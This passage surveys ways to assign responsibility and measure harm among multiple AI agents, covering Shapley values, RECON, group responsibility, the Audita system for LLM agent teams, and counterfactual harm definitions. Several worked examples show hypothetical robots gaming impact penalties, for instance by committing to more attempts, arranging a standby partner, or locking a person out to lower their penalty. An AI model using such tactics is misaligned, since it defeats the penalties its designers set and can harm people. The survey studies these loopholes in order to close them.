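Triantafyllou and colleagues noticed that an agent can reduce its degree of responsibility by being more determined to do harm. They start from a version of the measure for agents that act several times, in which an agent's degree is the largest value of m/k over all causes. Here m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause, and k is the number of actions in the cause and its contingency together.

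For the assassin with two chances to poison the water, the first poisoning is the cause and the second choice is the contingency, so k = 2 and the degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the assassin would have given up after the first chance, no contingency is needed, and the degree for the same poisoning is 1.

A robot could exploit this. Suppose the straight line is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and the penalty for a broken vase is 3 times the robot's degree of responsibility. A robot that would make only one attempt has degree 1, so it would get 10 − 3 = 7 on the straight line and prefers the detour. A robot ready to make three more attempts has degree 1/4, so it gets 10 − 0.75 = 9.25 on the straight line and drives into the vase.

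Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by not counting the agent's own actions in the contingency toward k, so the assassin has degree 1 under either policy. They also replace the maximum with a weighted average over all causes, so that an agent with more ways to change the outcome can receive a larger share. The division depends on the weights. In the drawn card game with 19 possible corrections, most of the responsibility moved from one team-mate to the other as the weighting included more of the corrections.

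The loophole comes from counting actions that we hold at their actual values. Chockler and Halpern's formula counts only values that have to change. The assassin actually did nothing at the second chance, so k is 0 and the degree is 1 without any correction.

The difference still matters when another robot provides the backup. If a second robot waits at the door, ready to take over, its decision to stay there belongs to the contingency. The correction removes only the first robot's own actions, so the first robot has degree 1/2 for a vase it broke alone, compared with 1 under the 2004 formula. The first robot could therefore halve its penalty by arranging for a partner to stand by.

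### The difference reward and the Shapley value

Engineers who train teams of agents often start with a joint penalty and work out how much of it to charge to each agent. The difference reward compares the joint penalty with what it would have been without agent i:

D_i = v(N) − v(N without i).

Here N is the whole team and v(S) is the penalty if the agents in S act and the rest follow the inaction policy. This is a quantitative version of the but-for test.

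The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, considers every smaller team as well. Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order, and that each pays for the increase in the penalty when it joins. The Shapley value is an agent's average payment over all orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of agents and the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i.

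Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 3, and two robots' carts hit the vase together, each hard enough to break it alone. The difference reward assigns each robot a penalty of 3 − 3 = 0, because the vase would still break without that robot. The Shapley value averages the penalty each robot adds over the two orders in which they can join. Whichever robot joins first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each is assigned 1.5.

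The table gives the amounts that the first and second robots pay in four cases.

| Case | 3 × degree of responsibility | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first cart hits; the second robot detours | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both hit together, either blow enough | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Both hit together, both blows needed | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
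| First cart a second ahead, either enough | 3 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Only the Shapley payments always add up to 3. But they are the same in the last three rows, even though the second cart hit an empty stand in the last one. This is because the Shapley value depends only on what each possible team would have brought about, and either robot alone would have broken the vase. The function v does not include whose cart hit the vase.

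Four conditions, or axioms, single out the Shapley value from all other ways of dividing a penalty:

- Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole. It assumes that there is a fixed amount to divide, so that charging one robot more means charging another less.
- Symmetry requires equal shares for two robots that would add the same amount to every team. It assumes that nothing else distinguishes them, including which of them got there first.
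- The null-player condition says that a robot pays nothing if it would add nothing to any team. This clears a robot that was charging in the next room, but not one whose cart arrived too late.
- Additivity says that if the penalty is the sum of two parts, a robot's share is the sum of its shares of each part. It assumes that we can judge two broken vases separately.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the same method to divide the part of an effect that passes through several agents, and prove that it is the only one that satisfies their axioms. The proof doesn't show that responsibility itself satisfies those axioms. Efficiency, in particular, only requires the shares to add up to the total, and they do so for any function v, however badly v describes what happened.

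For training, a division that misidentifies the cause can still give good incentives. Suppose both robots drive at the vase and either could break it alone. Together they get 20 − 3 = 17, against 18 if both detour. Under the difference reward, neither is penalized, because the other would have broken the vase anyway. Neither counts as a cause under the but-for test for the same reason. Under the Shapley value, each gets 8.5 on the straight line, so one of them switches to the detour for 9. The other would then bear the full penalty of 3 and get only 7, so it switches too.

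When four robots drive at the vase, each is penalized 0.75 and ends with 9.25, so all of them stay on the straight line. Together they save 4 and lose 3, so breaking the vase is the right choice if the vase is worth 3. But if the designer chose 3 to deter each robot, dividing the penalty weakens the deterrent as the group grows.

### RECON

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents RECON, a method for side effects that several robots cause together. In the paper's main example, warehouse robots carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot with a large shelf causes no problem, but several at once block the corridor for human workers.

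The robots first plan their tasks independently. A central monitor then scores the side effects of the combined plans, and if the score is too high, RECON divides the penalty. Each robot plans again, treating its share as a second objective that ranks below its task.

To find a robot's share, RECON considers other reachable states that differ only in features the robot controls and that matter for the side effect. For example, the robot might have carried a smaller shelf in the same place. Let R be the current joint penalty, R* the largest possible one, and R_i the smallest that robot i could have achieved in this way. Robot i's blame is

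B_i = R · b_i / Σ_j b_j, where b_i = ½ (R* + ε + R − R_i),

and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

As Rustagi and Saisubramanian say, this penalizes robots less if they are already doing their best, but the penalty may still be large. Suppose R and R* are both 10, one robot could have removed the whole penalty, and the other could not have reduced it at all. Ignoring ε, the first robot has b = ½ (10 + 10) = 10 and the second has b = ½ (10 + 0) = 5. Their shares are 10 × 10/15 ≈ 6.7 and 10 × 5/15 ≈ 3.3, so the robot that could do nothing receives a third of the penalty.

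The problem gets worse as the team grows. If one robot out of 25 could have removed the penalty and the other 24 could do nothing, that robot receives 10 × 10/130 ≈ 0.8 of the penalty and the others receive 9.2 between them. Shares also become more equal when the penalty is far below its maximum. If R is 2 and R* is still 10, the two robots in the first example receive about 1.1 and 0.9.

The term R* causes this. Rustagi and Saisubramanian include it so that no share is negative or larger than the joint penalty. One could instead drop R*, treat any negative reduction as zero, and keep ε. The shares in the first example would then be almost exactly 10 and 0. If neither robot could reduce the penalty alone, as when two carts hit the vase together, each would still be assigned half of it.

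In RECON the unwarranted share may do little harm, because a robot considers this share only when choosing between about equally good ways of doing its task. It would matter more in an ordinary impact penalty, because a robot penalized for damage it cannot reduce by changing its own conduct again has a reason to interfere by stopping the other robots.

RECON also relies on other assumptions. A robot acting alone must cause at most negligible side effects, which rules out a cart that can break a vase by itself. Robots receive no information about the side effects except their penalty, and the side effects do not interfere with the tasks. Each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own state and actions, so the method doesn't cover a robot that changes what another one does. The monitor must already have a function that scores side effects, so RECON divides a penalty but does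 not determine which changes deserve one.

Within these limits, RECON reduced the penalty more than the other methods in simulation when half of the robots updated their plans. Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated three worlds: the warehouse, a kitchen, and a seabed where robots carrying chemical samples could damage coral. They also ran two small physical robots with wheels in a layout where some side effects were unavoidable.

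| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| Task only | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward, which weighs the effect on others | 46.8% |
| RECON with a learned penalty | 10.3% |

The blame formula probably accounts for only part of the gap. On the real robots, RECON had an extra learning step that predicted penalties in situations the robots had not yet encountered, and the paper describes no such step for the other methods. The difference reward may also have been at a disadvantage because the paper defines it as comparing the current penalty with the largest one the robot could have produced, rather than with the penalty that would have occurred without the robot.

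### When only the group is responsible

Suppose two robots park so that each blocks a person's only way out. Removing either one leaves the exit blocked, so neither robot counts as restricting the person on its own. This is overdetermination again, and it leads to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a group is responsible but none of its members is.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, measure this kind of restriction. In their grid world, each agent can stay where it is or move up to four squares in any of four directions, which gives 17 possible moves. Let n_j be the number of moves that agent j can make without a collision, and let n_j(G) be the number it could make if every member of a group G had behaved as expected. The group's influence on j is

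(n_j(G) − n_j) / n_j(G).

In the simulations, the expected behaviour is to stay still, so this compares what the whole group does with the whole group doing nothing. Each of the two parked robots scores 0, but the pair scores above 0.

Blaming every group with a positive score would create the opposite problem, a responsibility glut, because a group can include bystanders. George and colleagues therefore test single agents first, then pairs, then larger groups, and stop considering an agent once they have found a group that needs it. They put agents in a lower tier if their influence appears only in combination with agents already found. This is a practical way to search for the smallest groups that Parfit's test requires.

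In one scenario, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. Scores for individuals show it restricting three of them, while scores for groups show it restricting all seven. George and colleagues also simulated three kinds of traffic, with 250 cases of each kind and eight agents per case. Group effects were most common when agents crossed aggressively and close together. In the robot scenario, the tiers put agents in nearly the same order as Shapley values did (rank correlation of at least 0.93). But Shapley values require a simulation for every subset of agents, so George and colleagues suggest using the tiers to find the responsible agents and Shapley values only to divide the penalty.

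Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, want to hold individuals responsible instead. They begin with a strict definition: an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it could have prevented it whatever the others did. If two robots choose at the same time and either can break the vase, neither could have guaranteed that it would stay intact, so neither is responsible.

Making the robots choose in turn narrows the gap. If the first takes the detour and the second, having seen this, drives into the vase, the second is responsible. If the first drives into the vase, nobody is responsible, because the second can no longer prevent the breakage and the first could not have guaranteed that the second would avoid the vase. But by taking the detour, the first robot could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for any breakage. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order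 responsibility.

They prove that if n agents each act once, in a known sequence, then for every bad outcome at least one agent is responsible at some order from 1 to n. Deciding whether orders up to d are enough to find a responsible agent for every bad outcome is harder than the NP-complete problem of finding an actual cause, and it gets harder as d increases.

The strict definition alone would be a poor basis for a penalty, because under it the first robot is not responsible even if it breaks the vase and the second takes the detour. Suppose instead that a robot loses 3 if it is responsible at any order. After the first robot takes the detour, the second gets 7 on the straight line and 9 on the detour, so it also takes the detour. The first robot gets 9 this way and only 7 if it drives into the vase, so neither breaks the vase. The method does not help in this way when robots choose at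 the same time. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic rules, such as give-way signs, already make drivers decide in sequence, which makes it clear who is responsible for a crash.

### Teams of language-model agents

Developers now face the same questions with teams of software agents. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's contribution as depending on three choices: how we change the agent, which combinations of agents we compare, and what we measure. The study varied each choice in teams of four to six agents that planned, wrote programs, searched documents and did office work.

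The difference reward, which scores each agent by removing it from the team, often ranked agents much as the Shapley value did, with between a half and a twelfth of the computation. The two methods disagreed most on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role. Removing either one made little difference because the other could do its work, so the difference reward gave most agents scores near zero. The Shapley value gave them credit for what they added to smaller teams. A third method uses less computation by having a language model predict how the team would do without an agent, but it was unreliable, disagreeing with actual removal in 30% to 52% of cases on one planning benchmark.

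The choice of what to measure mattered even more. Lu and colleagues audited a team of agents that gives medical advice by replacing the language model behind one agent at a time. Ranking the agents by their contribution to diagnostic accuracy gave almost the reverse of ranking them by their contribution to ethical reasoning. Replacing the specialist agent's model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score the most. Replacing the models behind three such agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without lowering accuracy. A robot's share of "the impact" could depend just as much on whether the measure counts broken vases, blocked doors or wasted time.

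*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system of the same name that combines the degree of responsibility with a secure record of what each agent did. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. To explain an accident, the system first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as a command to a machine that was locked. It grades the remaining commands with a version of the Chockler–Halpern degree, and reruns the events to check that removing each reported cause would have prevented the accident. An omission, such as a failure to order a halt, can also count as a cause. The system then checks separately whether each agent broke a registered duty.

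Du and Chen tested the system on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems, using three sets of 480 cases. They also built a benchmark of simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records, with 300 runs of each type. The error is the total difference between the reported degrees of responsibility and the correct ones.

| Method | Mathematics team | Two commands, either enough | Omission |
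|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that had no access to the correct answers did slightly better, with an error of 0.159. In 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, the system assigned no blame, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed the answer "none". The Shapley value had a lower error than Audita with the smallest language model tested (0.041 against 0.111).

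These figures are limited evidence for Audita, because Du and Chen define the correct answers by the same combination of duties and degrees that Audita calculates. A method that divides responsibility on other principles will score badly even if it applies them perfectly. The row without duties is more informative. On the mathematics team, the graded causal analysis alone did no better than removing one message at a time and much worse than the Shapley value, so Audita's advantage there came from the duties.

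The benchmark's preemption cases also seem easier than a case where a second cart arrives just too late. Removing one message at a time produced no errors on them, which suggests that the preempted command would not have caused the accident even without the first.

Du and Chen separate causing an accident from being at fault because an agent can cause an accident without breaking any duty. Suppose a robot follows the rule "drive into the vase if the other robot beeps, and otherwise behave". If the other robot beeps, the vase breaks, and without the beep it would have survived. The beeping robot is therefore a but-for cause with degree 1, and no improvement to the record can change that. Under Audita's rules it is not at fault, because beeping broke no duty. Du and Chen prove that an agent whose recorded conduct complied with its duties can never be found at fault in this way, however the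 other agents conspire.

The proofs assume that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that nobody steals a signing key, and that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. The last assumption would fail in the vase room, where a robot can make a person step aside just by moving its cart.

The verdicts also depend heavily on which duties the operator registers. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of incidents.

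## Defaults, norms and harm

A registered duty explicitly specifies what an agent should have done. Every other account relies on a similar specification, though often an implicit one. A comparison with inaction needs a do-nothing action, the but-for test needs an alternative to the action, and Shapley values depend on what the absent members of a team would have done. The alternative was obvious in most of the cases so far, because the robot drove a cart into a vase and could have gone around it, but it is less obvious when the robot did nothing.

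### A robot that fails to catch a vase

Suppose the person bumps the stand and the vase slowly tips over. The robot is close enough to catch it but stays still, and the vase breaks. Let K = 1 if the person bumps the stand and G = 1 if the robot catches the vase, so V = K · (1 − G). The vase would have survived if the robot had caught it, so the robot's omission is a but-for cause and therefore also a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

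But a neighbour's robot was standing in the doorway and could also have caught the vase, so its failure to do so passes the same test. Most people would blame only a robot whose job was to look after the vase, if they blamed a robot at all.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the same puzzle in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. A homeowner goes away in hot, dry weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour caused the flowers to die, even though they agree on what depends on what in the story. Halpern and Hitchcock trace the disagreement to different views of what is normal.

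They add a ranking of possible worlds by normality to the causal model. A world here is any assignment of values to the model's endogenous variables, even one that violates the equations. To show that an action caused an outcome, we need a counterfactual world in which neither occurs. They call this world a witness, and admit it only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. The ranking therefore limits which counterfactuals we can use to show causation, without changing which are true. If several causes have admissible witnesses, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause.

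For the falling vase, the relevant worlds are the actual world, one where the person doesn't bump the stand, and one where the robot catches the vase.

| View of omissions | Held by | Ranking of worlds | The robot's failure to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Beebee, Moore | no bump, then actual, then catch | not a cause |
| Lesser causes | Dowe, Hall | no bump, then catch, with actual no higher than catch | a lesser cause than the bump |
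| Always causes | Lewis, Schaffer | no bump and catch about equal, with actual no higher | about as good a cause as the bump |
| Causes if they violate a norm | McGrath | catch at least level with actual only if the robot had a duty to catch | a cause only if it had that duty |

Only McGrath's view distinguishes between the two robots. An inaction baseline in effect adopts the view of Beebee and Moore, since it treats doing nothing as the normal course. That view requires a clear line between acting and not acting, and Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that there always is one. For example, it is unclear whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath is acting or omitting to act. Similarly, a robot whose gripper needs power to stay closed can drop a vase by doing nothing.

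Experiments confirm that norms affect what people call a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock describe one by Knobe and Fraser in which a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, leaving the receptionist with none for an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, people gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant. When both were allowed to take pens, the assistant's rating went up, even though the assistant had acted the same way. If a penalty followed these judgements, a robot could lower its share of the penalty by working alongside agents that behave worse.

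Mill and Lewis thought that singling out some causes in this way had no philosophical justification. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already describe the objective part of causation. They see nothing wrong with norms affecting claims about actual causes, because those claims assign responsibility after the event.

However, we must be able to apply the norm before we know what caused what. "Professors must buy their own pens" meets this condition, but Halpern and Hitchcock point out that "don't cause problems" does not. This seriously restricts impact measures, because "don't cause side effects" has the same form. The designer needs more specific rules, such as "keep the cart away from the stand" or "catch anything that falls".

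### What the ranking fixes

The ranking does solve the problem of needless padding, which the structural definitions could not distinguish from one of two carts hitting a vase together. In the padding case, the witness is a world where there is no padding and a person stumbles. This world is more normal than the actual one in one respect and less normal in another, so Halpern and Hitchcock treat the two as incomparable, and the padding is not a cause of the vase's survival. With the two carts, the witness is a world where carts don't hit vases, which is more normal than the actual one, so each cart still counts as a cause. Halpern's 2008 version put all worlds in a single order, so it had to rank one of the two padding worlds as more normal than the other.

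The ranking also helps with the visitor who walks close to a vase only because it is padded. We can credit the padding only if we consider a world where the visitor walks just as close to a bare vase. That world is abnormal for this visitor, so the ranking excludes it.

Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that ranking worlds by normality fails in their antidote example, where the assassin sees which drink contains the bodyguard's antidote and poisons the other. The victim survives only in worlds where the poison and the antidote are in the same drink. Those worlds are less normal than the actual one, given what the assassin wants and can see. The ranking therefore excludes every witness and implies that nobody caused the death.

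A defender of the ranking could add the option of not poisoning anything. If the ranking puts obeying the law above the assassin's usual habits, a world with no poison is an admissible witness against the assassin. The ranking still excludes the bodyguard's witness, because it requires the assassin to poison a protected drink. This gives the right answer, but only because the modeller added an option and decided that the law matters more than habit. The criticism is fair if a definition should work without such choices.

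### Two definitions of harm

An impact measure may count any change, but people mostly care about changes that leave someone worse off. The counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, applies the but-for test to well-being. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. The analyst chooses a default action ā, which need not be inaction. If the agent took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is

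h(a, y) = Σ_{y*} P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where U is the person's utility and y* ranges over the outcomes that the default action might have had. The expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, and an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its advantage over the default in expected utility.

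Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. The other cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have the same survival rate, but the first never kills anyone who would have lived without it. If the allergy is unrelated to the disease, half of the patients who die on the second treatment would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

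The robot that prevents every accident but breaks as many vases itself is similar, with expected harm and expected benefit both equal to 0.1. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent maximize U − λh, where λ sets how much it should avoid harm. The λh term is an impact penalty that counts only losses.

They also prove that an objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can't replace such a penalty. If the person's utility depends enough on the outcome, then for any such objective, some change in how outcomes arise would lead the agent to do needless harm, even after retraining. The theorem doesn't show how likely such changes are.

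In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but symptom improvement by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on assuming that a patient's random variation carries over from one dose to another, which trial averages can't confirm.

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility d instead of a default action, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition instead of the but-for test. An action harms a person if

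1. the person's utility is below d, and
2. taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The action strictly harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse with nothing held fixed.

### Where they disagree

Preemption shows why Beckers and colleagues wanted a stronger notion of cause. If the first robot's cart breaks the vase a second before another cart would have, the owner would have lost the vase anyway, so the basic formula gives zero harm. Under the causal definition, the first robot harmed the owner. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a version of their formula that counts only selected causal paths, leaving out the one on which the first robot's action prevents the second cart from hitting the vase. Beckers and colleagues object that there is no rule for choosing the paths,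 so the analyst can tailor the result.

A default action handles omissions better than a default utility does. By default the neighbour's robot stays out of the room, so it did no harm by failing to catch the vase, while a robot assigned to guard the vase would have done harm by the same failure. A default utility applies to the outcome, whichever agent is being judged. If the person harmed the owner by bumping the stand, the default utility d must be higher than the utility of a broken vase. But then the neighbour's robot also meets both conditions, because catching the vase would have saved it. Richens and colleagues make this objection with a story about a woman who doesn't give away her golf clubs, which would have scared off a robber. Beckers and colleagues could answer by adding a normality ranking, since they say that most of their analysis also works with other definitions of actual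 causation.

In cases of "preventing worse", the action does some damage but averts more. Suppose the person is falling towards a shelf with two vases, and the robot stops the fall with its cart but breaks one vase. If the default is to stand still, the basic formula gives no harm and a benefit of one vase. Counting only the direct path gives a harm of one vase. Under the causal definition, the robot harmed the owner but did not strictly harm them.

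Richens and colleagues argue that people judge some such cases as harm and others not. A thief who steals $1 from someone, and so stops another thief from taking $2, seems to have harmed the victim. Someone who shoots a captive to spare them death by torture seems not to have harmed the captive. The same equations describe both cases, so to tell them apart, they count only the direct path for the thief and all paths for the shooter. Under the causal definition, both the thief and the shooter did harm, but not strict harm.

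In the table, the default utility is the utility of having every vase intact. In the second-to-last row, the robot breaks a vase while following its approved route, which is also the default action. In the last row, a friend replaces a vase that the robot broke.

| Case | Default action, all paths | Default action, direct path | Default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cart a second ahead | no harm | harm | harm |
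| Neighbour's robot doesn't catch the vase | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Robot breaks one vase to save two | no harm | harm | harm, but not strict |
| Robot breaks a vase on its approved route | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Robot breaks a vase and a friend replaces it | no harm | harm | no harm |

The approved route example is a version of an objection by Beckers and colleagues, in which a doctor follows the guidelines but the patient has a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, so the analyst can compare the treatment with no treatment instead.

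Under the causal definition, an agent can also count as causing harm when it had no control over the outcome. In another example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning within range of two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot the soldier if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so under the definition the officer harmed the soldier. As in the bodyguard example, the weakness comes from holding another agent's response fixed.

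An impact penalty that uses a default utility can also give the robot a reason to interfere with people. Suppose the robot takes the detour for a reward of 9, can't catch falling vases, and would lose 0.2 by locking the person out. The person breaks the vase in 10% of runs, and the penalty for harm is 3. Leaving the door unlocked, rather than locking it, is a cause of every accident. With a default utility, the robot therefore expects 9 − 0.3 = 8.7 if it leaves the person alone and 8.8 if it locks the door, so it does better by locking the door. If leaving the door unlocked is the default action, the robot gets 9 for leaving the person alone and has no reason to lock the door.

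### Predicting harm from behaviour

Even if everyone agrees on a default, an observer may be unable to tell how much harm an agent expects to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study agents that choose actions as if they had a causal model of the world. They assume that the agent correctly predicts how often each action succeeds, and that the observer sees those frequencies but not the model.

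Let p be the success rate of the action and p₀ that of the default. The expected harm is the probability that the default would have succeeded and the action fails, and it lies between

max(0, p₀ − p) and min(p₀, 1 − p).

(The theorem as printed gives the range for the case where both would succeed, which does not match the paper's definition of harm.) For both treatments in the earlier example, p₀ is 0.5 and p is 0.8, so the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.2. An observer can't tell which of the two treatments does no harm.

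The short cut that shakes the floor leaves the vase whole in 70% of runs, compared with 90% by default. The robot's expected rate of harm is therefore between 20% and 30% of runs, the same range that the threshold and sliding models gave. For the robot that trades one vase for another, both rates are 90%, so vases break as often as they would if it never touched one, and the range is 0 to 10%.

Bellot and colleagues also consider how likely the action would have been to do damage in cases where the default went well. The agent's behaviour limits this probability to a range too, 22% to 33% for the short cut. The ranges widen if the agent's estimates of the success rates may be wrong. A designer who wants to know whether a robot expects to do harm therefore has to examine its model of the world as well as its behaviour.

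### Can a default be neutral?

The case against a neutral default rests on pairs of situations with the same causal structure. Beckers and colleagues compare not tipping a waiter in the United States with not tipping one in a European country where nobody expects it. The equations and utilities can be the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those must give the same answer for both, but only the American waiter seems to have been harmed. The extra input is what the waiter could reasonably expect, and people can disagree about that. Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default.

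Researchers who design impact measures have a practical reason to resist this conclusion. If someone has to specify what should happen in every new environment, a penalty saves little work over listing the side effects by hand. These researchers would rather use a default that describes what does happen.

Two such defaults appear in the philosophical literature that Halpern and Hitchcock review. One is the state of the system at a chosen starting time, and the other is the course the system would follow if undisturbed. These are close to the starting-state and inaction baselines and have the same faults.

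A third candidate is whatever usually happens. Frequencies are objective, but the robot's own conduct can change them. If the robot breaks the vase on most runs, a broken vase becomes normal. The designer can avoid this by using records from before the robot arrived, but those records can't show that someone has since given the robot the job of catching vases. Halpern and Hitchcock also warn against treating what is common as correct, as schools did when they forced left-handed children to write with their right hands.

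A simple default can still work well where there is an established practice to return to. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that gives a human expert a short list of possible answers. The default is that the expert decides alone, and the method searches for settings that keep the expected harm below a limit the user sets. Drug trials similarly use a placebo as the default.

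The argument from matching structures seems decisive against a neutral definition of harm, and it applies equally to side effects that depend on omissions. But a penalty can work without a neutral definition if it has a default that the robot can't shift and that is acceptable to fall back on. Choosing that default requires a judgement about the robot's job, because facts about the room don't determine whether the default should be to catch falling vases or let them fall. Suppose catching a vase reduces the robot's reward by 1, the need arises in 10% of runs, and the straight line is now clear and worth 10. If the default is to let vases fall, the robot gets 10 by ignoring them and at most 9.9 by catching them. If the default is to catch them, the expected penalty for ignoring them is 0.3, so the robot gets 9.7 by ignoring them and 9.9 by catching them.

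The judgement matters most when the people affected disagree about it. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital says that using the software is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. More data on how often the software and the doctors miss tumours would not resolve the dispute.
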